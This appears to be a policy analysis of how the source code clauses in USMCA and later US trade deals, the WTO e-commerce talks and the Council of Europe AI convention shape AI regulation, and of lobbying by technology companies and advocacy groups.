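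Rethink Trade describes such clauses as international preemption because they rule out policies that legislatures have not yet debated. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, makes a similar case in Policy Options, arguing that Canadian labour and consumer regulators need to audit algorithms on a schedule, not only when they suspect a violation. He wants to exempt defined categories of system from the clauses, which seems a sensible compromise because most software would stay protected.

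Jones and colleagues question whether the clause does much for companies. Governments known for forcing disclosure haven't signed treaties that contain it. The owner of the code normally can't invoke it, whereas trade secret and copyright law already let a company act for itself in domestic courts. Jones and colleagues would prefer to remove source code clauses and strengthen the rules on trade secrets. Failing that, they would define source code narrowly and include a broad exception for regulation.

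The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, were among the groups that filed comments for the 2026 review. According to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review*, nearly every major industry group asked USTR to keep the digital chapter intact. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* defends the source code clause as protection for intellectual property against forced disclosure, and argues for expanding the chapter to cover AI and security.

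*Reinforce, Don't Reopen*, by Diego Marroquín Bitar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, gives a reason to want such protection even among neighbours. It describes a Mexican tax rule requiring companies to give the authorities permanent, real-time access to platform data, with no independent oversight and no clear limits on other uses. Mexico has also moved its telecoms, competition and privacy regulators into the executive branch. The rule concerns data rather than code, but it suggests that the safety of regulatory access to code would also depend on the regulator.

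Marroquín Bitar would address AI in a side letter without reopening the digital chapter. The letter would include common definitions of risk, mutual recognition of safety standards and a standing working group, which might help regulators share work. But if it did not address Article 19.16, the meaning of "specific" in that article would remain unresolved.

The best argument for secrecy in advanced AI is the risk of theft. Whoever steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a copy at a government agency gives thieves another target. This risk justifies careful handling, such as having inspectors work on the developer's premises, but not a rule against inspection, since the USMCA already requires safeguards when a regulator obtains code.

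CCIA defends the chapter on its record, saying no credible evidence has emerged that the rules would constrain reasonable changes to US law. This may well be true of the United States, given the clause's ownership test. But in the same filing, CCIA says trade rules could be "a useful constraint" on British efforts to weaken encryption. The companies value these rules because they restrict governments, and they bind Canada, Mexico and the United States alike.

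### Has anyone used it against an AI law?

No government is known to have challenged an AI law under Article 19.16. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), kept by ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, had found no completed panel report on any part of the digital chapter by 18 October 2026. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the source code clause had "not been tested yet", according to openparliament.ca.

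This supports CCIA less than it might seem to, because Canada has had no AI statute to challenge since its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025. Legislators may also avoid the conflict in advance. For example, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, its trade officials asked for narrower provisions on access to source code, to match the EU's trade agreement with the United Kingdom, according to Euractiv reporting recounted in Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*. Jones and colleagues conclude that the EU had to scale back its ambitions as a result.

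The European episode involved a different agreement, with broader exceptions than the USMCA has. But it shows that a source code clause can affect an AI law without any formal dispute, so the number of disputes is a poor measure of such a clause's effect. Nobody has shown a similar retreat in Canada, Mexico or the United States, although officials would rarely have reason to publicise one.

New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the source code clause in the successor to the TPP did not adequately address concerns about bias in algorithms and training data. The government then stopped negotiating such clauses.

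Governments can also apply pressure without a panel. In June 2025, during trade negotiations with Washington, Canada agreed to scrap its digital services tax even though no panel had ruled on it, and it completed the repeal in March 2026. If American companies objected to a future Canadian AI law, the threat of tariffs might matter more than the exact meaning of "specific inspection".

### Industry's requests in the 2026 review

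The USMCA expires in 2036 unless all three governments extend it, and they had to hold a joint review in July 2026. USTR asked for public comments in September 2025, about two years after it had withdrawn its support for source code rules at the WTO. The comments are public, so anyone can compare them with a new text.

CCIA advised USTR to avoid reopening the digital chapter, since bargaining might weaken it, but proposed an AI annex if the governments did make additions. Among other things, they would promise to:

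- refrain from requiring disclosure of model weights as a condition for marketing an AI application;
- base mandatory rules on risk, avoiding "arbitrary numerical thresholds" of users or computing power that disadvantage particular suppliers;
- rely on industry-developed standards where these exist;
- make sure that copyright exceptions let developers train models without liability;
- confirm that the agreement's existing digital trade rules apply to AI.

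The item on weights would settle the uncertainty in the Canadian example in the developer's favour. CCIA's summary includes no exception for investigations, although a final text might add one. The item on thresholds could matter as much for safety rules. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation. Whether such a threshold was "arbitrary" would become a question of trade law.

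Other groups asked for less on AI. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wanted USTR to keep the existing protections for source code, encryption keys and algorithms. Public Citizen asked it to remove the source code clause.

Rahimian Bajgiran argues that CCIA's requests predict American policy. CCIA filed its comments in November 2025, and in March 2026 USTR's annual report on foreign trade barriers named Canada's plans for a government-controlled "sovereign cloud" for the first time, in language close to CCIA's. The timing and similar wording are a reasonable sign of influence on that issue. But Canada had published its request for information on the cloud in August 2025, so USTR could have noticed it without CCIA, and the report exists partly to collect complaints from exporters.

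He goes further and calls the AI annex a US proposal. As of October 2026, ICPA had found no published government proposal on model weights or AI source code, so on the public record the annex remains a request from a trade association.

On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the agreement. American officials cited the deal's "shortcomings", according to Van Dyk's *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’* (2026), which uses the Canadian name for the pact. The refusal triggered annual reviews that may continue until 2036, but the agreement remains in force, including Article 19.16.

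Three weeks later, on 22 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky wrote to Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, urging him to remove the source code protections from any revised agreement (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026). They asked who in the administration had discussed the subject with technology executives or lobbyists, when, and with what result. They also asked whether officials had promised secrecy provisions in return for donations to Trump's campaign, inaugural fund, presidential library or White House ballroom, and gave Greer until 5 August to reply.

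The questions about meetings are the right ones for tracing influence because the answers would supply dates. The letter offers no evidence of an exchange for donations. It also overstates industry's request. It describes a ban on asking how weights operate, but CCIA had proposed to stop governments from making disclosure of weights a condition of marketing. Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026) reports that USTR did not immediately comment. It also quotes an October 2025 filing in which CCIA listed forced disclosure of model weights and training data among threats to the supply of AI services across borders.

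The talks since then have mostly concerned other subjects. When American and Mexican officials met in late July, their published agenda included cars, steel, agriculture and electronic payments. Canada suspended its talks with Washington in August after a dispute over, among other things, Canadian rules requiring streaming services to promote local content. Canada's retaliatory tariffs took effect on 8 September, and the United States responded by banning some Canadian goods.

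USTR has begun preparing for the 2027 review. *USTR initiates next stage of USMCA review* (Neuffer, 2026) reported in October that the agency was again seeking comments, due by 12 January 2027. Companies and their critics can therefore both renew their requests on source code.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, met Trump for just under 20 minutes on 18 November and described the negotiations as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*). By 3 December, Greer was suggesting that the three countries could reach an interim agreement around the coming G20 summit and do the technical work afterwards (EconoTimes, 2026, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*). If they reach one, negotiators could still draft an annex or side letter on AI during that technical stage, after the leaders have announced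 the deal.

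## The Indo-Pacific talks and the US reversal at the WTO

In late 2023 USTR gave up the digital rules that mattered most to technology companies, both at the WTO and in the talks on an Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), even though the companies had easy access to the officials in charge. When President Biden took office in 2021, the companies had reason to expect that USTR would keep writing digital rules they liked, as it had in the USMCA, which had taken effect six months earlier. The United States opened the IPEF talks in May 2022 with 13 countries, including Japan, India and Vietnam, and planned to include a digital chapter.

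### Emails to Amazon and Google

The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) released *Big Tech's Big Con* on 2 May, six days before the next round of the Indo-Pacific talks. Its main evidence is a set of emails between trade officials and technology companies that Demand Progress, a progressive coalition, had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Every company employee named in the report's table had once worked at USTR.

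| Date | Sender | Recipient | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Karan Bhatia, Google | Katherine Tai, then US Trade Representative | Raise concerns with South Korea about a bill on app stores |
| October 2021 | Arrow Augerot, Amazon | Jayme White, a deputy to Tai | A longer talk about the EU's Digital Markets Act |
| January 2022 | A USTR official | An Amazon lobbyist | Meetings between Sarah Bianchi, another deputy, and Amazon's Michael Punke and Jennifer Prescott, partly about the Indo-Pacific talks |
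| February 2022 | Bianchi's staff | Augerot | Help with arranging those meetings, and a meeting with Augerot |
| February 2022 | Bianchi's staff | Behnaz Kibria, Google | A 30-minute "off-the-record" call about Indo-Pacific strategy, especially its digital part |

Punke had been a deputy trade representative and the US ambassador to the WTO, and Bhatia was a deputy trade representative from 2005 to 2007. Bianchi's job covered Asia and services, so Bianchi was the senior official below Tai for the region and for digital trade.

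The emails prove that Amazon and Google had access to USTR officials before the talks opened. Bianchi's staff wrote to both companies in early 2022, which Senator Warren's office says was more than two months before the public had any indication of what the framework would include. The officials asked for input, telling Kibria that they wanted to hear from "experts like yourself". That description fits Kibria's past work at USTR but leaves out Kibria's current employer. Other groups could submit written comments, and USTR held listening sessions for them, including one for the October 2023 round.

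None of this went through the advisory committees. Kibria didn't need a committee seat or background check to take a video call, and no charter or federal officer governed the conversation. Talking off the record would have left less of a trace, but the invitation was a government record, which is how it became public.

The emails are much weaker evidence about the text. They mostly concern scheduling, so they do not record what anyone said in the meetings or, in some cases, whether the meetings took place. USTR's position on data and source code already suited the companies, so lobbying in 2022 could have succeeded without changing the wording. Comparing drafts from before and after a request, which is the best test elsewhere, can't detect that kind of success.

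Industry groups also made their requests in public comments to the government on the framework. The Coalition of Services Industries, which represents Amazon and Google among others, submitted 16 pages, and CCIA submitted 15. According to Warren's office, industry groups wanted rules against reviewing AI code or algorithms in advance, free movement of personal data, and a ban on discrimination broad enough to apply to competition law. Private meetings may have made those requests more persuasive, but the emails cannot show by how much.

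The exchange about South Korea comes closer to showing an effect. The Korean bill would stop dominant app stores from forcing developers to use the stores' own payment systems. Bhatia wrote to Tai on 5 August 2021 that the bill singled out Google and Apple. Tai replied the next day, promising to "touch base" with counterparts in Seoul. Warren's office concludes that Tai "appears to have done exactly what Bhatia wanted", but the reply shows only that she promised to contact the Koreans. South Korea passed the law that year. If Tai did raise the matter, Google influenced an American official's agenda but did not change Korean law.

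The emails also involve Jonathan McHale, the USTR official whose change of view Li described. Months before leaving for CCIA in June 2022, McHale told Google lobbyists which issues might come up in talks with Mexico and asked what they thought was the best response. Trade officials ordinarily ask exporters about foreign barriers, but it looks worse when the official soon takes a job with a group that represents the exporter. Warren's office offers no evidence that anyone had discussed the job at that point.

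The American Prospect, which regarded Tai as a progressive on trade, concluded from the emails that the officials around her were not serving her well. That is too kind to Tai, who herself thanked Bhatia in July 2021 for an "ability to be candid" in private meetings and later asked for his thoughts on European technology policy.

### The withdrawal in Geneva

Sukumar and Basu's *The China Gambit* (2025) traces American support for open data flows at the WTO to the 1990s. In 2017 the United States and 70 other members began a separate initiative on electronic commerce, after the WTO's own work programme had failed. China joined in 2019, and by 2023 about 90 members were taking part. The United States had proposed binding rules on data flows, data location and source code, much like those in the TPP and the USMCA.

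On 24 October 2023 USTR (2023) announced that it would stay in the talks but no longer supported proposals that might hinder domestic debates. It explained that many countries, including the United States, were re-examining their approach to data and source code, and that it wanted to leave "enough policy space" for those debates.

If Congress barred companies from selling Americans' location records to foreign data brokers, a binding rule on data flows would let another WTO member complain that the law blocked transfers a business needed. The United States would then have to defend the law under an exception.

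Sources differ on how many proposals USTR dropped. WTTL's *WTO JSI Participants Shocked by US* counts three, while the South Centre's *U-turn by the U.S. Trade Representative to rein in the Big Tech* (2023) counts four. The fourth was probably a ban on discriminating against foreign digital products, which American business groups also listed among their losses.

The decision surprised other negotiators. According to WTTL, Singapore, Japan and Australia, which were coordinating the talks, had backed the American proposals but did not comment at the meeting. Canada and the United Kingdom expressed concern. China, which had opposed several of the provisions, asked for a detailed explanation. The South Centre welcomed the change as vindicating developing countries, which had argued against such rules for seven years.

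USTR had "paused" similar proposals in the Indo-Pacific talks earlier that October, according to *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. In November the United States withdrew its support for them but stayed in the wider framework. The companies that had discussed the framework's strategy with a deputy trade representative in 2022 therefore did not get the digital rules they wanted from it.

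### Why USTR changed its mind

One explanation is that USTR's stated reason was its real one. Officials wanted freedom to regulate technology companies at home, and trade rules could get in the way. Sukumar and Basu cite scholars who attribute the American preference for non-binding agreements to antitrust and workers' rights. USTR also faced public pressure on this point. In March 2023 the American Economic Liberties Project's Rethink Trade programme argued in a report that the Indo-Pacific rules would undermine American plans on privacy, monopoly and AI. In April, Warren and other lawmakers told USTR that regulating Google or Amazon was not "trade discrimination", according to *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Reiterate Concern over Big Tech Pushing Digital Trade Rules* (2023).

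Sukumar and Basu think that explanation leaves out China. They examined official documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that the United States retreated from binding rules while its officials were warning about Chinese access to American data. After the withdrawal, President Biden restricted bulk sales of sensitive data to countries of concern, Congress voted to force the sale of TikTok, and the Commerce Department moved against Chinese software in connected cars. Tai defended the reversal in 2024 by saying that data flows into China but not back out.

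Two points support this account. China was part of the WTO talks, so an American promise there could have covered transfers to Chinese companies. When the United States declined to endorse the draft WTO agreement in July 2024, it objected that the exception for essential security was inadequate.

But most of the evidence about China comes from after October 2023, and USTR didn't mention China in its announcement. Sukumar and Basu also place a G7 statement on "trustworthy" data flows only days before the withdrawal, though their timeline dates it to May, five months earlier. Their account is weakest on source code, because USTR's concern about forced technology transfer gave an official worried about China a reason to keep the source code rule.

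Concern about domestic regulation probably accounts for the retreat on source code, while both concerns could have contributed to the retreat on data flows. Neither explanation requires any one group to have won an argument in private.

### The business case, and the Chamber's own emails

Business groups had a substantial case against the decision. Murphy (2023), then the Chamber of Commerce's head of international policy, predicted "swift and painful" effects on American companies and their workers. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO* (2023), business associations told the White House that forced disclosure of source code helps hackers, which is a reasonable concern when the government demanding the code is a source of cyberattacks.

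They could also point to Congress. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* notes that Congress had written these objectives into trade law, and that the House approved them by 385 votes to 41 and the Senate by 89 to 10. Those votes were on the whole USMCA, which also covered cars, dairy and labour rights. Still, the goals a legislature sets for its negotiators are one of the better available measures of the public interest, and by that measure the reversal went against it. Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee and had complained about secrecy in the TPP, strongly criticised USTR's decision.

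The Chamber then filed its own requests for USTR's correspondence, as Demand Progress had, and argued from the results that Rethink Trade had steered the agency. Sukumar and Basu quote one of the released emails, from January 2023, in which Rethink Trade's director, Lori Wallach, asked Tai to keep the data rules of the TPP and USMCA out of the Indo-Pacific framework. Wallach argued that some of the countries involved had agreements with China that kept data flowing, so American data could reach China through them.

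On timing, this is better evidence of influence than the emails to Amazon and Google, because Wallach made a specific request and USTR fulfilled it within ten months. But elected lawmakers had publicly made much the same request, and officials had their own reasons to act. The email is also a poor guide to what persuaded Tai, since advocates tend to choose the argument they expect an official to accept, and Rethink Trade's public case was mostly about privacy, monopoly and AI. Rethink Trade plausibly influenced the decision, but saying it "steered" the decision would require evidence that USTR would otherwise have kept its position.

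In both cases, people with contacts at USTR could make their case privately, and everyone else learned about it from records that the other side had requested and released. An exporter who relied on the data rules could fairly complain about Wallach's email, just as a privacy group complains about Kibria's call. Rethink Trade had published its arguments, but so had the companies. Warren's office recommended that USTR and the Commerce Department disclose visitor logs and informal meetings, and a fair version of that rule would also cover advocacy groups.

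The cases differ in what each side stood to gain. Google and Amazon would have saved money or avoided regulation under the rules they wanted. Rethink Trade had no product to protect, but it could still be wrong, and nobody elected it to represent consumers. Capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, concerns an industry's influence over its own regulation, so the term doesn't fit an advocacy group well, though an agency can still rely too heavily on one.

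The policies each side sought also differed in how easily later governments could reverse them. A binding rule on source code restricts later governments until they renegotiate or leave the agreement, whereas the next administration can restore a withdrawn proposal, as the Trump administration soon did. This is a reason to scrutinize private requests for binding commitments more closely than requests to hold off, though the withdrawal did have a lasting effect in Geneva.

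### The agreement that went ahead without Washington

In July 2024 the remaining negotiators released a "stabilised text" that did not mention cross-border data flows or data processing. By 2026, 67 members, about 40 percent of the WTO, were moving towards putting the Agreement on Electronic Commerce into effect among themselves under interim arrangements.

Adding the agreement to the WTO's rulebook requires consensus among all members, which its supporters have not obtained. At a meeting in July 2026, India and Pakistan asked what authority allowed the WTO's director-general to agree to hold the ratification documents and WTO staff to support the agreement. According to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026), Pakistan said it had no objection to the substance. The United States said the text was not a WTO agreement. The supporters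 circulated written answers to India on 24 September.

Some governments are going ahead with the agreement anyway. Switzerland opened a consultation on it on 14 October 2026, which runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, *WTO: New agreement on digital trade*). Meanwhile, the wider WTO's related moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions has lapsed, and a General Council meeting ended without reviving it, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

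The second Trump administration has pursued the old US position country by country in negotiations over its tariffs, but this text still does not include that position.

### Digital promises in the tariff deals

President Trump announced sweeping "reciprocal" tariffs in April 2025 and then negotiated with individual countries over their rates. Malaysia and Cambodia signed the first two Agreements on Reciprocal Trade on 26 October 2025, about two years after USTR's announcement in Geneva. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) counts ten by August 2026. The other eight are with Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan and Taiwan. Each takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures. Arrangements with the EU, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom are looser frameworks for further talks.

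All ten agreements restrict demands for source code and include promises not to discriminate against American digital services. Some also have country-specific terms. Malaysia, for example, agreed to stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay 6 percent of their Malaysian revenue into a domestic fund. Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* summarizes the data clause as referring to transfers "across trusted borders". That fits Sukumar and Basu's prediction of small deals that promote digital trade while keeping data away from China. They also expected Washington to keep preferring informal arrangements, but CCIA describes the ten agreements as binding.

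The source code clause in these agreements is broader than Article 19.16 of the USMCA. It bars partners from requiring Americans to provide "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. The exception for regulators has almost the same wording as the USMCA's and covers only source code and algorithms expressed in that code.

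This difference could matter if Indonesia required developers to hand over a model's weights for safety testing before release. Weights probably fall outside the USMCA's ban, but they could easily count as proprietary knowledge under the Indonesian agreement. That agreement's exception expressly allows regulators to demand code in a specific investigation, but it does not mention weights. Indonesia could argue that a one-off demand during an investigation is not a condition for doing business, but that argument would be harder to make for a test that every new model had to pass.

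A dispute panel might settle such a question under the USMCA, but these agreements leave it largely to the governments. Usually, a government with a complaint should seek consultations where practicable and may then act under its own law. Under the agreement with Bangladesh, the United States may reimpose its tariff if consultations fail. The source code duties also fall almost entirely on the United States' partners. Cambodia may not demand an American company's code, but the United States makes no such promise about Cambodian companies. The agreement with Taiwan only affirms that American authorities have no such measures in place.

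Partners could still win some changes. Malaysia, a member of the TPP's successor, kept exceptions for critical infrastructure and for orders to bring code into compliance with the law. Both resemble limits in the TPP. Bangladesh's ban applies only to "involuntary" transfers.

Eight of the agreements also set out detailed procedures for making regulations. Argentina, for example, must publish proposed rules, invite comments from "domestic and foreign" parties and consider those comments. It has three years to start. American AI companies will then have a right to comment on an Argentine AI rule before it takes effect. Foreign consumer groups will have the same right, which makes a published consultation far better than a private call. The United States has asked its partners to be more open about their regulations than it was about the drafts of these agreements.

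### Who had a say in the deals

The published agreements do not show who commented on the drafts, and the advisory committees were not required to publish closing reports on these executive-led deals. USTR's weekly calls gave advisors regular contact with officials but did not always give them the final terms.

The wording suggests that the negotiators started from older texts. The exception for regulators copies the USMCA, so a company that helped shape that wording in 2018 may have influenced ten more agreements without further lobbying. The origin of the phrase "other proprietary knowledge" is more interesting, but finding out who proposed it would require the drafts and the dated correspondence.

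Public Citizen obtained two months of emails between industry and USTR officials under President Trump, and reports that they mention "off the record" conversations and personal meetings. Several threads are incomplete. Public Citizen concludes that the administration repeats the companies' demands as policy, but the emails are better evidence of regular private contact, which the Biden-era emails also showed. The two administrations held opposite views on the WTO proposals, so such contact cannot by itself explain what either decided.

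Lobbying through public comments is easier to trace. On 28 October 2026 CCIA (2026) sent USTR its list of foreign digital trade barriers, in response to the agency's annual request for comments. If the same barriers appear in USTR's next report on trade barriers, that may only mean that the two agree, as with Canada's sovereign cloud. The Reuters reporter David Lawder wrote that Warren had complained to Jamieson Greer, Tai's successor, about a list of ten digital grievances that USTR had posted online. The list included the EU's Digital Markets Act, which Amazon had raised with USTR in 2021, but American officials of both parties had publicly criticised that law since then.

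According to PYMNTS's *Sen Warren Accuses White House of Using Tariffs to Help Big Tech*, Warren later objected that the bilateral talks targeted the kind of online safety laws that let governments act against Grok, the xAI chatbot that generated millions of sexually explicit deepfakes.

Britain, which presents itself as a leader on AI safety, is negotiating a digital trade agreement with the United States. An October 2026 report by the British coalition Trade Justice Movement, summarised by the Australian campaign network AFTINET (2026), warns that source code rules like those in recent American deals would make it much harder to require safety tests or independent audits of AI systems. The warning is probably overstated for tests that only send questions to a finished model. For audits that need the model's weights, much would depend on whether Britain accepts the words "other proprietary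 knowledge" in the agreement.

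## The Council of Europe convention on AI

Trade officials, whose job includes winning export markets, wrote the digital rules in all these agreements. The first binding international treaty on AI came instead from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The Council has no equivalent of the American cleared advisors. If its AI treaty still came out much as companies wanted, the trade setting cannot fully explain industry's influence.

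States that ratify the convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about it and challenge its decisions. The convention applies existing human rights to AI and creates no new ones. It sets out broad principles, which each state turns into domestic law.

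*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study, reconstructs the negotiations from documents and seven interviews. The interviewees were a government participant, two members of the negotiating committee's bureau, a European Commission representative, an AI expert, and one person each from civil society and the private sector. They were recalling talks that had ended more than a year earlier, and only one could speak for companies.

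### From an open committee to a closed drafting group

The work began fairly openly. In September 2019 the Council set up an ad hoc committee to advise on whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. Only member states could take decisions, but companies, academics and campaign groups could speak, submit papers and join working groups. A public consultation in spring 2021 drew 260 responses. Respondents broadly supported a binding treaty but disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly. A minority, particularly from business and the technical community, feared that rigid rules would stifle innovation or fall behind the technology.

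A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in January 2022, with Thomas Schneider of Switzerland as chair, and in June the Council's ministers told it to negotiate a treaty. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry could take part in its plenary meetings. Organisations that were not already observers needed the consent of every member state, and Hoxtell writes that this requirement probably kept some out.

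In January 2023 the governments moved the drafting into a separate group that only potential signatories could join, and they restricted its documents.

| Stage | What companies and campaign groups could do | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc committee, 2019–2021 | Speak, submit papers, join working groups | Feasibility study, consultation results, outline of a treaty |
| Plenary meetings of the negotiating committee, 2022–2024 | Attend, speak and comment on drafts | Drafts in February and July 2023, final draft in March 2024 |
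| Drafting group, from early 2023 | Nothing, since only states could join | Nothing officially |

Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the United States had proposed excluding civil society. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also says that governments excluded civil society "at the behest of the USA". Both accounts may well come from the same Euractiv story, so they don't necessarily confirm each other.

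Hoxtell's interviews are separate evidence that responsibility for the closed drafting was shared more widely. The Commission, which negotiated for the EU, at first favoured open drafting. It gave way after some EU member states sided with the United Kingdom and the United States in pushing for confidentiality. This account comes from civil society and Commission interviewees, and the latter had an obvious reason to remember the Commission as the more open party. The United States probably led the push, but as an observer without a vote it needed European governments to agree.

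### Speed, leaks and the protests

Officials gave Hoxtell much the same argument for confidentiality that American negotiators had made for the TPP. They said that a group made up only of states would work faster and speak more candidly, and that leaks of governments' positions had been complicating the talks.

The governments were partly responsible for the time pressure behind the argument from speed. Commission officials had deliberately slowed the talks until November 2022, when EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023, and the Council had set a deadline of March 2024. Closing the group also did not stop the leaks. Statewatch published the first draft, with comments on it from states, corporations and campaign groups, in the same article that reported the exclusion.

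Campaigners objected at once. In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), critics called the decision "startling" and said it conflicted with the committee's terms of reference. Hoxtell also sees a conflict, because those terms required meaningful participation by civil society. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, issued a statement with six other organisations that month (AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*). In July observers wrote to the chair that they "deeply regret" the exclusion (ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023)).

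The restrictions also made it harder for observers to comment on drafts. The committee gave them little time to respond. Observer organisations could not show restricted documents to their members, so they had trouble collecting members' comments. Campaigners often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure governments had noticed them.

Even so, outsiders could see much more than in the trade negotiations. The committee published a consolidated draft in July 2023, eight months before the talks ended, whereas the TPP governments released their full text only after concluding the deal. No company had a privileged right to read the restricted papers. Microsoft and AlgorithmWatch were both outside the drafting group, which is fairer than showing the text to only one of them.

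### The clause on private companies

The longest dispute was about whether the convention should cover private companies that develop and use AI on their own account. Under an opt-out model, it would cover companies unless a state exempted them. Under an opt-in model, it would cover public bodies, and each state would choose whether to extend it to companies.

The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom wanted the opt-in. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's summary, adds Israel to the group. It reports that these governments threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, and that the January 2024 plenary ended in stalemate. The EU wanted the opt-out. Its AI Act would regulate private firms anyway, and the Commission argued that AI could endanger rights no matter who used it.

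The EU could also easily accept a looser treaty, because the convention could not weaken the AI Act and Europeans would therefore lose little. The Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, cared more about attracting signatories beyond Europe than about strict wording. The United States had no vote, but it had leverage because the Europeans badly wanted its signature.

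The opt-in side largely won. Article 3 applies the convention to "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". Each party must also address the risks from other private activity "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take other appropriate measures, and it must declare which, a requirement the Commission had insisted on.

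Hoxtell describes the result as an exemption for most private sector activity. That is slightly too strong, because no party may ignore the risks that companies create. But "other appropriate measures" is a loose phrase, and a government could probably argue that a voluntary code was enough.

The convention covers a welfare ministry's use of software to flag suspected benefit fraud, even if a contractor runs the software. If a bank uses similar software to refuse loans, whether a rejected customer can rely on the convention's principles depends on what the country has declared. Norway declared on signing that it would apply the principles to private actors. Ukraine declared that it would take other appropriate measures. The EU declared on ratifying that it would apply them by implementing the AI Act, so companies in Europe can expect few if any duties beyond those they already have.

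### What civil society gained

Campaign groups lost the argument over companies and also failed to win explicit bans on unacceptable uses of AI. The convention leaves bans and moratoria to national authorities. The groups asked for clear duties at the research and development stage, but governments feared that these would stifle innovation. The compromise acknowledges the risks of design and development and lets states decide what to do about them.

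They did change some of the text. Hoxtell credits civil society with three results:

- Article 16 requires states to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- The explanatory report, which the drafters published to guide interpretation, has added language on environmental impact assessments.
- The convention excludes national security activities, but on the understanding that states conduct them "in a manner consistent with applicable international law".

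Article 16 is the most valuable of these because it puts a recurring duty on governments. The evidence that campaigners won it is limited and comes largely from the civil society interviewee, who had reason to claim a success. Governments may already have been moving that way, since the committee was also developing a method for such assessments. The language on national security mostly restates duties that states have under other treaties. The explanatory report is not binding, although the European Court of Human Rights could consult it.

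The environmental wording is probably the best example of influence by argument. EU representatives supported it in plenary, and both the Commission and civil society interviewees described the exchange. The government participant told Hoxtell that campaigners' arguments had affected negotiating positions. So observers outside the drafting group could get changes, though mainly where a powerful delegation took up their request and the change demanded little of governments.

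### Companies with little to ask for

Companies were also outside the drafting group, but they don't seem to have minded much. Private sector participants in the plenaries included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Telefónica and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). Hoxtell's interviewees said these participants gave little input because they realised early on that the treaty would be largely uncontentious for them.

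Industry's requests were fairly modest. Companies wanted the convention to fit with existing frameworks and to define AI narrowly, in line with the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They opposed blanket duties that would affect different types of company unevenly. Most governments already held similar views. American companies expected no new regulation from the treaty, and companies in the EU would have to comply with the AI Act anyway.

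This account comes from three interviews, only one of them with a company representative, who might well have preferred to describe industry as relaxed. But the attendance lists are public, and Hoxtell notes that private sector attendance dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft. Companies that felt threatened by the draft would normally have sent more people.

Closing the drafting group therefore hurt campaigners more than companies, even though the rule applied to both. Campaigners needed to be in the room to change the direction of the talks, while companies were content with the direction and lost little by being excluded.

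The convention also shows that keeping industry out of the drafting room does not prove that the text is independent. American negotiators said they could accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, and the companies never had to argue for this in Strasbourg. That leaves open why the American position suited the companies so well.

### Influence at home, state interest or coincidence

Companies may have already influenced the American position in Washington. US negotiators told other governments that they could not agree to commitments that went beyond domestic policy. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law, mostly through executive orders. If companies had helped to keep Congress from passing an AI law, they would have limited what US negotiators could accept in Strasbourg without attending the talks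 themselves. Li's study of USTR provides a precedent for industry influence before any text is drafted.

The theory that company lobbying shaped the US position is plausible, but no documents support it so far. Müller's *Battle in Strasbourg* presents a joint statement by eleven civil society groups that calls for a counterweight to "companies' lobbying", but this is not a dated request from a company to the US delegation. Hoxtell says the United States was clear about its position from the beginning, so the ICC's published comments, which concern the July 2023 draft, cannot have caused it. Congress also fails to pass bills for many reasons other than lobbying.

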